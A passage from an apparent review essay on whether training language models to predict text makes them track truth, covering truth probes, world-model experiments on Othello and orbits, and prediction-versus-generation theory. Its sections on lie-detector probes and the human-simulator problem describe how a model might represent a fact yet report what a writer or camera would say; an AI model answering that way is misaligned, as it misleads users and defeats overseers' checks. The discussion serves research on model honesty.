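Others who give this reply object to the training objective itself. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, contrast passing on what others have said with finding out how things are. Perception and science are ways of finding out, because new evidence from the world can overturn their results. Children do both, and the two sometimes conflict, as when a child copies every step of a demonstration, including the steps that achieve nothing. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik regard language models as a technology for passing on what others have said, like print or libraries, and argue that nothing in the models' training serves to find things out.

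They tested this with problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses, a round-bottomed teapot, which would do the job, and a stove. Children aged three to seven picked the useful object 85% of the time, adults 96%, GPT-4 76%, and OpenAI's slightly older text-davinci-003 only 9%. These were models of 2023, and the gap between them was already much larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the children, so the results only weakly support the idea that a model needs more than text to innovate. Choosing a teapot is also little evidence about whether a model would reject something that everyone believes.

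Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, took a similar position in a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*. He argued that imitating people who have a model of the world is not the same as having one. In his view, language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. But the two are hard to separate, because predicting what reporters will write in tomorrow's newspaper would involve predicting much of what will happen tomorrow.

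Both objections infer what a model contains from what training rewards, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, think this is a mistake. They compare a language model to an investor who cares only about profit. It would be silly to conclude that the investor has no beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs help the investor make a profit. In the same way, keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict the next token. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the inference that a model trained to predict words can't represent the world.

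The comparison with an investor also supports this reply. An investor who plans to hold shares for thirty years needs to know how the company will do, but one who plans to sell them next week needs to know what other investors will think then. If they are all going to overrate the company, the short-term investor can profit by predicting that. A model predicting the hundred books about the flood is like the short-term investor, and a model predicting the repair bills is like the long-term one. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that some settings put little pressure on a system to form true beliefs, and that some favour having no beliefs at all. They conclude that whether language models track the truth is largely an empirical question.

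They also tried to answer it by looking inside a model, Meta's LLaMA with 33 billion parameters. They trained probes on its internal activity for statements labelled true or false. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts left out of their training, but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training raised accuracy on the negated versions only to 53–60%. The probes had evidently learned to detect something other than truth that accompanies it in simple positive sentences.

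Better probes might handle negation, but they could still be detecting "commonly believed" rather than "true". People have to label the statements, so they use ones whose truth is well established. Nearly all of these are also commonly believed, so a probe for either property would do equally well on them. Some researchers avoid labels and look for a consistent signal, meaning one where the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method mostly detected the presence of a negation. They also show that consistency can't single out truth even in principle. A statement is either true and commonly believed or it isn't, so the probabilities of those two cases also add up to 1.

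To separate truth from belief, researchers need cases where the two differ. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) created such cases by having three models adopt personas, such as a conspiracy theorist, who reject well-known facts. They collected 8,916 answers and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona. The probes would fail this way if they followed what the imitated speaker believes. But the result is stronger evidence against the probes than for the reply, because the probes could also be responding to some other feature that usually goes with truth, and a model may well represent a fact that a given probe misses.

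### The writer's surroundings

The reply works only if a model can represent a writer without representing much of the world the writer lives in. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) find this implausible, at least for very capable models, because what people do and choose to write depends on their environment. To illustrate how background knowledge changes a prediction, they imagine a model that has just processed the news that Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about Hubinger, the model might infer that Hubinger wants to go home to family, but if its training data showed that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there has been an earthquake.

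Their argument exposes a gap in the screening-off point. A writer's belief about a fact screens off that fact only if the fact can't affect the text in any other way, and often it can. In 1854, most London doctors blamed cholera on bad air. Records of the dead still gave their addresses, and in Soho the addresses clustered around a water pump on Broad Street. A predictor that had only the doctors' theory would predict deaths wherever the air was foul. One that linked the disease to the water would predict the addresses better, although the doctors didn't believe in the link. Everything in the writer's mind at the moment of writing, taken together, still screens off the rest of the world. But much of it records the writer's surroundings, so a full model of the writer would include a good deal of the world.

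A model may represent the surroundings and still describe them incorrectly when someone asks. Hubinger and colleagues compare the process that turns events into training text to a camera, and the model to a predictor of what the camera will show. If a thief steals a diamond and puts up a screen that hides the theft, a good predictor will predict a picture of the diamond. It may also represent the theft, but a user can only tell it what the camera has shown and ask what the camera will show next. Similarly, the prompt "In what year did the flood happen?" is one more piece of text, and the best prediction of what follows may be 1852 even if the model represents 1853 as the correct year. Alignment researchers call a closely related problem the human-simulator problem.

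How much of the world a model needs to represent also depends on the writer. Hubinger and colleagues expect models to represent a writer's immediate environment in detail and more distant things only roughly, because each extra bit of detail improves prediction by less. The flood is part of the immediate environment of a builder writing a repair bill in 1853, so Premise 1 holds for the bill. A historian writing about the flood in 1990 is surrounded by books instead, so a model that predicts the historian needs to know what the books say but needs little knowledge of the river.

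## Whether predicting text demands more ability than writing it

Predicting what a historian will write about a flood may take little knowledge of rivers, but it could still take abilities that the historian lacks. Premise 2 holds that predicting text can take more ability than its writers have. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a series of examples against the intuition that a model that learns to imitate people never needs to be cleverer than the people it copies.

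### Text that is easy to write and hard to predict

One example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. To write a line, a person picks two primes, say 89 and 97, and multiplies them to get 8,633. The predictor is given only 8,633 and must factor it to predict the rest of the line. This is quick for small numbers. With primes of 300 digits, a computer can do the multiplication almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product.

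If the smaller prime always comes first, the product completely determines the next entry, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would have zero loss on it. A predictor that can't factor has to spread its probability over a vast number of primes, so its loss is about 1,000 bits. Being able to factor would therefore reduce the loss by about 1,000 bits per line, even though the writer of the list never needed to factor anything.

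Yudkowsky makes the same point with hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of characters and are very hard to reverse. A programmer can easily print a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A model would have to reverse each hash to predict the text that follows it.

Such lists are rare, but a lot of text reports results its writer merely looked up. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the instruments showed, and a news story reports what happened that day. A clerk can copy the temperature from a thermometer without knowing any meteorology, but knowing a lot of it would help someone predict the clerk's next entry. This example matters more for truth than the primes do, because the clerk's entries depend on the weather.

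In other examples, text is hard to predict because of how the writer produced it. People may spend days revising a passage that a model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. They also make mistakes, and predicting which mistakes someone will make takes more ability than making them. Yudkowsky imagines a person inventing a series of nonsense words, ending with "mongo". Anyone can do that, but a mind would have to be extraordinary to give "mongo" a 20% probability in advance.

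### Factoring and hashing in December 2026

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard or that hash functions are hard to reverse, so new algorithms could in principle invalidate both examples. In December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The accompanying guidance does not say that anyone has broken a particular algorithm. It even suggests 3,072-bit RSA, an encryption method that would fail if factoring became easy, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move to newer standards.

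Despite its headline, Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) notes that no AI company had publicly announced a way to crack RSA. In a reaction collected in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers that the trouble is probably with 256-bit elliptic curves, which depend on a different mathematical problem from RSA, and that RSA might be fine for now. None of these reports mentions an attack on a hash function. Based on the public record, both of Yudkowsky's examples still work, though the one about primes looks less secure than it did a year ago.

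The argument requires only that writing the line take less ability than predicting it, not that factoring be impossible. If a model learned to factor 600-digit numbers, it would be doing something the writer of the list could not, which is what Yudkowsky says the task can reward. The examples of looked-up results don't depend on cryptography.

### Kulveit's reply

In a comment replying to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit accepts that the task isn't capped at human level, and that in the limit its difficulty is unlimited. He disputes Yudkowsky's inference that models are training on a harder task than being human, and that it would therefore be surprising if they came to think as people do.

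Kulveit points out that brains predict too, and argues that predicting everything that reaches a person's senses is about as general and difficult as predicting everything on the internet. For example, a friend of his helped analyse the data used to detect the Higgs boson, work that required a predictive model of particle collisions. Yudkowsky responded that he had meant only to rebut the claim that training on human text can't require more than human ability. He agreed that the broader comparison would be false.

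Kulveit's other objection, which matters more here, is that we can infer very little about what a system will learn from what its loss function would reward. People would gain a lot from predicting lottery numbers, for example, but they can't do it. Brains and models both have limited resources, which go where they reduce prediction error most for the amount used. A mind that was very intelligent but still limited would probably not put much effort into predicting the word after "ringa" in a string of nonsense.

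He applies this to mistakes as well. Random mistakes are like lottery numbers, so trying to predict them is mostly wasted effort. The simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to run the process that produces it. If writers always forget to carry when they add, a model can predict their sums by adding without carrying, which takes no more skill at arithmetic than they have. Shared errors are usually systematic, so this is a serious problem for any argument that the difficulty of prediction makes a model more truthful.

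Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by noting that training follows the slope of the loss and doesn't have to reach its minimum. On this view, the argument depends on whether a model about as able as a person could still lower its loss by becoming a little more able. It clearly could when predicting weather reports, since slightly better meteorology gives slightly better predictions. It probably couldn't when predicting hashes, because a method that almost cracks a hash may predict no better than guessing.

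People often run together three claims in this debate:

- The ceiling of the prediction task is above human level.
- Training brings models close to that ceiling.
- The ability that models gain beyond the writers' goes into getting things right, and not into guessing better what the writers will say.

Yudkowsky's examples establish that the ceiling is above human level, and Kulveit agrees. Premise 2 requires only this, but the conclusion that models can be more truthful than people also requires some version of the other two claims.

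### A source with two states

Computational mechanics, a branch of the physics of complex systems, precisely describes the asymmetry between writing and predicting text. It treats a source of text as a machine with hidden states. At each step, the machine emits a symbol and either changes state or stays in the same one, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees the symbols but not the states, so the best it can do is maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to each state.

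Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, give the rule for updating this belief. Write $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ for the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$, and $b(i)$ for the observer's probability that the machine is in state $i$. After the symbol $x$, the new belief is

$$b'(j) = \frac{\sum_i b(i)\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b(i)\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}$$

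*Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (2011) uses a machine called the Simple Nonunifilar Source as an example. The machine has two states, A and B. In state A it always emits a 1, then either stays in A or moves to B. In state B it either emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and returns to A. If each choice is a fair coin toss, the machine produces runs of 1s separated by single 0s.

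After a 0, the observer knows the machine is in A. After one more symbol, which must be a 1, the machine is equally likely to be in A or B. If another 1 follows, the update rule gives B a probability of 2/3. B was less likely than A to produce that 1, but the machine may also have moved from A to B. After $n$ 1s in a row, the probability of B is $n/(n+1)$, a special case of a formula in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017). The chance that the next symbol is a 0 is half the probability of B, so it is 25% after one 1, 33% after two and 37.5% after three, rising towards 50%.

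These percentages are all different, so a perfect predictor must count the 1s since the last 0, however many there are, which takes infinitely many states. The machine itself needs only two states. It stores one bit, while the perfect predictor stores about 2.71 bits on average, as *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) reports. The average is finite because long runs of 1s are rare.

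Jurgens and Crutchfield explain that perfectly predicting the output of a finite machine like the two-state source typically takes infinitely many states. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) gives the general inequality that producing a sequence never requires storing more information than predicting it does. This is Yudkowsky's point, reached without cryptography. Researchers have also found beliefs about a source's hidden state encoded inside small transformers, the type of network that language models use.

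But the same source also supports Kulveit. The table compares the perfect predictor with cruder ones.

| What the predictor keeps track of | Number of states | Loss per symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except how common 0s are | 1 | 0.81128 |
| The last symbol | 2 | 0.68872 |
| The number of 1s since the last 0, up to five | 6 | 0.67792 |
| The number of 1s since the last 0, without limit | Infinite | 0.67787 |

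Perfect prediction takes infinitely many states, but a predictor with six comes within 0.00005 bits of it, so a training process with limited resources would gain little by adding more. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) found something similar for a simpler class of sources. The gap between the memory needed to predict those sources and the memory needed to generate them is largest when successive symbols are nearly independent, which is also when the past is least useful for prediction.

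### Learning more than the source contains

A model might pick up abilities that its sources lack even if training stops well short of the ceiling. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that any learner with limited computing power can learn things that the process behind its data does not contain. This can seem impossible under standard theory, because no predictor can beat the true distribution of the data, and the paper calls it one of three apparent paradoxes of information.

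They start from all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit $T$, and pick the one with the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left(|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right)$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data $X$ using that program. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the program that minimizes the sum the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The remaining bits encode what still looks random to that learner.

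With unlimited time, a short program could predict the data by running the generating process on every possible hidden state and discarding the ones that don't fit. A learner with less time can't do this. It needs shortcuts, which take extra bits to write down, so the best program it has time to run can be much longer than the one that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues suspect that there is no fixed limit on how much longer, but they have not proved it. They give Sutskever's example of a detective novel, whose author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, without having to infer the murderer from the clues.

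The researchers tested the idea on small artificial worlds. One was a row of 32 cells, each black or white, in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They used a fixed rule called rule 30, which produces results that look random. They gave a language model the starting row with a few cells hidden and trained it to predict the row four steps later. The program that generated the data only had to run the rule forwards and then hide some cells, but to predict well, the model had to work out what the hidden cells could have been. The model reached the best possible loss, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This is consistent with trying every combination, though the researchers inferred that strategy from the loss and did not look for it inside the network.

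In an easier experiment, a program produced sequences of 512 symbols from a random table of probabilities, such as how often a 3 follows a 5. The model received the table with some parts missing. It learned to use the probabilities it had and to estimate the others by counting what followed what in the sequence so far. Its final loss matched the lowest that these two methods together can achieve. The program that wrote the sequences never estimated anything, so this is perhaps the clearest case in the paper of a model learning a useful skill that its source lacked. The estimated epiplexity was higher when the model received part of the table than when it received all or none of it.

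A learner with little computing power may also extract more structure than one with a lot. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the distant future of another row of cells, under rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide. A model that predicted the final row directly seems to have learned more about these patterns as its training compute increased. A model that wrote out the intermediate rows did worse at first. Past a certain amount of compute, it suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because it had found the simple rule that generates the patterns. So high epiplexity may mean that a model has learned many rules of thumb instead of the deepest explanation, which would take too much computation to use.

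How much a model learns also depends on the order of the text, as it does with the primes. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves is mechanical, but working out the moves from the position is harder. Models trained with the position first had higher loss and extracted more structure. After further training on new tasks, they were as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This is evidence that a harder prediction task can teach a model something more useful.

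Making the task harder doesn't always help, however. When the researchers ran rule 30 for 48 steps and trained a model to predict the result from the starting row, it made no progress. They also prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator, a program whose results no fast algorithm can tell from chance, has almost no epiplexity. A model in training would probably learn just as little from hashes and products of enormous primes, even though these are the most dramatic examples of how much ability prediction can demand.

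### People and models at the same task

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people's ability to predict text directly in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web and showed them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, participants were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

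An earlier, often cited estimate put people well ahead of GPT-3, but Shlegeris and colleagues explain that it came from extrapolating far beyond the weak models its authors tested. Their own comparison has problems too. People are not used to dividing text into tokens, and the gap between people and models shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. In a second experiment, participants gave odds on which of two tokens was the real one. They did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, though probably in part because people are bad at giving precise probabilities.

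The models in these studies were tiny by the standards of 2026, but the results are still useful because GPT-2 was much worse than people at writing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. Models had already passed human level at prediction by 2022, though they were still far from the best possible performance. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that their lead may come partly from storing more general knowledge than a person can, and that a model could have such a lead and still be poor at planning.

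### Where the extra ability goes

Being better than people at predicting text could mean knowing more about the world or knowing more about writers. The examples so far differ in this respect:

| Text | What the writer does | What would improve the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A product followed by its prime factors | Multiplies | Factoring |
| A temperature record | Copies a thermometer | Meteorology |
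| The end of a detective novel | Chooses a culprit | Working out what the novelist intended |
| Invented words | Says whatever comes to mind | Knowing how this person's mind works |
| An answer about knuckles and arthritis | Repeats a belief | Knowing who holds this belief |

In every row of the table, predicting the text can take more ability than writing it. But only in the factoring and meteorology rows would that ability let a model get something right about the world that the writer didn't know. Someone who could always predict which writers will blame arthritis on knuckle-cracking would understand people very well, but might know nothing about joints.

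In the mathematics of hidden states, a predictor estimates the state of whatever produces the text. For the temperature record, that state includes the weather, but for the answer about knuckles it may include little more than what the writer has heard. So the mathematics also gives no reason to expect a predictor to track the world rather than the writer.

A model can be much better at predicting text than at answering questions truthfully. GPT-3 was nearly twice as accurate as people at guessing the next token, but it repeated many of their misconceptions on TruthfulQA.

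## Whether good prediction produces a model of the world

A model that predicts text better than people do has learned something they lack, but we can't tell what from its score. Premise 3 is that training produces a representation of the causes of the text. This is hard to check on ordinary writing, because nobody has a full list of what caused it. Researchers therefore use small artificial worlds, such as board games and simulated planets, where they know the true state at every step. These are easy cases for the premise in one respect, because the state produces the data directly, without a writer who might be wrong about it.

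### What counts as having a world model

Suppose a network predicts the next move in a board game from a list of the moves so far. The state of its world is the position of the pieces. Researchers have used three standards for whether such a network has a model of its world:

- A probe can read the position from the network's internal activity.
- Changing that activity to match another position changes the predicted moves to suit it.
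- When the network learns a new task from a few examples, it extrapolates by way of the position, so it treats two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position.

Meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting the others. A security camera's footage may include a clock, so anyone can read the time from it, but the camera doesn't use the time. A commuter may take the right turns every day and still be unable to point towards home from the office.

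### Othello and hidden states

The best-known experiment uses Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. The transformer received only the moves, but probes could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When the researchers changed this activity to match a different board state, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

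Their probes were small networks themselves, and simpler linear probes did badly, so the probes might have been computing part of the board state instead of just reading it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They showed that a linear probe works well if it is trained to classify discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of by colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. In the original network, the internal representation of the board also affects the predictions.

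In Othello, the moves so far determine the position, but often the data leaves the state uncertain. The best predictor then keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, as it did for the two-state source. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in small transformers trained on artificial sources. One source had three hidden states, and the beliefs an ideal observer could reach formed a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 activity values reproduced this fractal, but not when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input.

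Another of their sources produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. The second bit is random whatever the first one was, so knowing the first bit helps only in predicting the third. The network was trained only to predict the next token, but it still represented whether the first bit was 0 or 1. Distances between its internal states closely followed distances between the ideal observer's beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31).

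These networks were tiny and had trained on the same sources they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models prompts of 20,000 letters, each from an artificial source. They had designed 30 of the 40 sources themselves, so the models had probably never processed anything like them. At the best layer, probes recovered the ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing a belief with a different one moved the predictions towards what the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not.

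The models' actual predictions were typically about as good as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, even though in most cases the models' internal activity contained enough information to do better. Balcells and colleagues also chose sources that models can predict well, and they could not rule out that their changes worked only through the part of a belief that concerns the next letter.

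A network can store beliefs about a large world compactly if the world consists of independent parts, by keeping a separate belief about each part. For example, ten independent switches have 1,024 joint states, so a belief over all the joint states takes 1,023 numbers, but separate beliefs about each switch take only ten. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), experiments have found that transformers do keep separate beliefs when a source consists of independent parts.

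### Good orbits and bad gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also causes tides and makes apples fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

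They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals, and converted each coordinate into one of 7,000 possible tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on about 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not trained on, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

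To find out what the network had learned, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. It tests the network's inductive bias, which is how the network fills in the cases that a few examples leave open. Unlike the probes described so far, this probe does not use the network's internal activity.

In a simpler world from the same paper, someone walks along a line of five positions, starting at the left end, and each step is left, right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second position. Suppose a network that has learned to predict such walks is then trained on an example in which "right, right, left" has the label 1. If it extrapolates based on the final position, it should also give "right, stay, stay" the label 1.

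Vafa and colleagues gave every position a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences. They did this 100 times with new labels, starting from the same pretrained network each time. Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that a sequence $x$ leads to, and $m_D(x)$ for the network's answer after fine-tuning on the dataset $D$. Two scores then compare its answers across datasets:

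$$\text{Respecting the state} = P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{Distinguishing states} = 1-P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Both scores are needed because a network that gives every sequence the same answer respects the state perfectly but can't distinguish one state from another. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. On the line of five positions, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal step, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

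For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The labels were simple functions of this state, and the researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a model given the true state as input. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

They also tested gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

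$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. On one sample of systems, the program found that the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all equally senseless. When the researchers did the same with the oracle, they recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

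Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb that worked for orbits but not for anything else. They also ran a small test on three commercial language models from 2025, giving each the positions in five solar systems and a few force values without saying what the values represented. Most of the results were poor, but this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

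### How much of the board transfers

The same paper reports mixed results for Othello. The table compares a transformer that had learned to predict moves with one trained on the new tasks from scratch.

| Test on Othello | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting the board (score) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Distinguishing boards (score) | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Saying which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
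| Saying which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Saying whether black has more discs along the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Judging by the two scores, learning to predict moves did not help the transformer use the board to extrapolate, but it helped a great deal with new questions about the board. The mismatch may arise because the scores are based on random labels, which give similar boards unrelated answers. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to give similar boards the same answer, so it would score badly at distinguishing them but would not have that problem when counting discs.

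Vafa and colleagues suggest another reason, and some of their other results fit it. Two different boards can allow exactly the same legal moves, so telling them apart does little to help a network predict legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. If this is typical, a network learns roughly as much about the world as its predictions require. That is a weaker claim than premise 3 appears to make, and a model might well leave out facts that rarely affect what people write.

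### Whether fine-tuning damages what it tests

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and argue that fine-tuning had destroyed the representation of physics it was supposed to reveal. They left the pretrained network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the strength of the force from the network's activity. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe given only the raw coordinates and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network.

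Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened the network's representations of speed and distance, while its representation of mass survived. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have already learned something it hadn't. In a simulated supernova that their networks had failed to learn, probes on the unchanged networks found almost nothing, but a fully fine-tuned network still reached a correlation of 0.71, presumably because it learned the answer during the test.

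This is good evidence that poor performance after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a network never represented the state. But it doesn't fully explain the senseless formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on about 9,000 systems with stars of many different masses. Also, a probe may be able to read the force from a network that doesn't use it. The force depends on distance, so any network that tracks distance contains much of the information a probe needs. The two papers are compatible if the force was readable in the pretrained network but did not guide what the network learned during fine-tuning.

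### Kepler's account and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the transformer failed and attribute this partly to the 7,000 tokens. The network has to learn from data that token 3,000 is next to token 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the learned map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't measure distance can hardly work out gravity, because gravity depends on distance.

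Liu and colleagues therefore used plain numbers for the coordinates. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from small errors before they built up. Predictions improved, but the network still did not represent the force precisely. Whether it did so turned out to depend on its context length, the number of past positions it could use.

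In Newton's account, two positions are enough to calculate the next. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the star at step $t$, $M$ is the mass of the star and $\Delta t$ is a short time between steps, then

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term bends it towards the star. Kepler's account instead finds the ellipse through the past positions and continues along it. This needs a longer history, since fixing the shape of an ellipse around a star takes at least three positions.

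Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the quantities that each account needs:

| Positions the network could use | Fit for the force (Newton) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented forces almost perfectly with two positions and ellipses almost perfectly with a hundred. The evidence comes only from probes, and the world is simpler than the one Vafa and colleagues used because all its stars have the same mass.

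Kepler's and Newton's accounts predict the same orbit for a single planet, so even a perfect record of that orbit, however long, could not show which account is more accurate. If another star drifted past, the planet would leave its ellipse. Newton's account could predict the new path by adding the star's pull, but Kepler's could not predict it. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents forces to handle such unfamiliar cases better, though they did not test this. Similarly, a model that stored when the flood happened and one that stored only what books say about it would make the same predictions about the books but different predictions about the repair bills.

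With realistic networks, prediction may favour the account that is less useful for other problems. The networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse drawn through many points is less sensitive to small errors than a force calculated from two. Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's account only by withholding information that would have improved the predictions, which they did because they already knew Newton's law. Kepler's ellipses aren't false, but a network trained to predict orbits learned the shape of the path and not its cause, and premise 3 is about causes.

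A third group, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), tried teaching the physics directly. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, they trained transformers to predict both a planet's next position and its angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved the transformers' long-range forecasts, even though they did not use the angular-momentum output when forecasting. But a more accurate readout of a physical quantity did not always come with better long-range forecasts.

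### Facts that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether language models can infer facts that their training documents don't state, using data closer to ordinary text than orbits or board games. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a well-known city and one of five cities with code names, such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no statement said so. One distance places a city on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third settles which is right. The well-known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the coded one, so the model couldn't identify it from a nearby city.

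When the researchers then asked the models which cities the codes stood for, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use what they had learned about a city's identity to answer other questions. When asked to choose a food eaten in the coded city over foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%. The models had not trained on questions like these and did not reason in writing before answering.

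Other tasks used the same approach:

- After training on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, models could write a definition of most of them and run them backwards.
- Some models trained on single flips of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and others on one that did so 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could tell from a model's answers which coin it had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.
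- Models that had to identify an unlabelled mixture of two functions did better than chance but still did poorly.

GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training statements in the prompt instead, and it essentially failed on the cities and coins tasks. This suggests that the models combined the evidence during training rather than recalling separate statements when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, but Treutlein and colleagues still describe the ability as unreliable.

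This supports premise 3 more strongly than the orbits do, because the models applied what they had inferred to new kinds of question. It also shows that a language model can state a fact that none of the documents about it stated. But GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in pretraining, so it only had to recognise the city from unfamiliar evidence, which is much easier than discovering something new.

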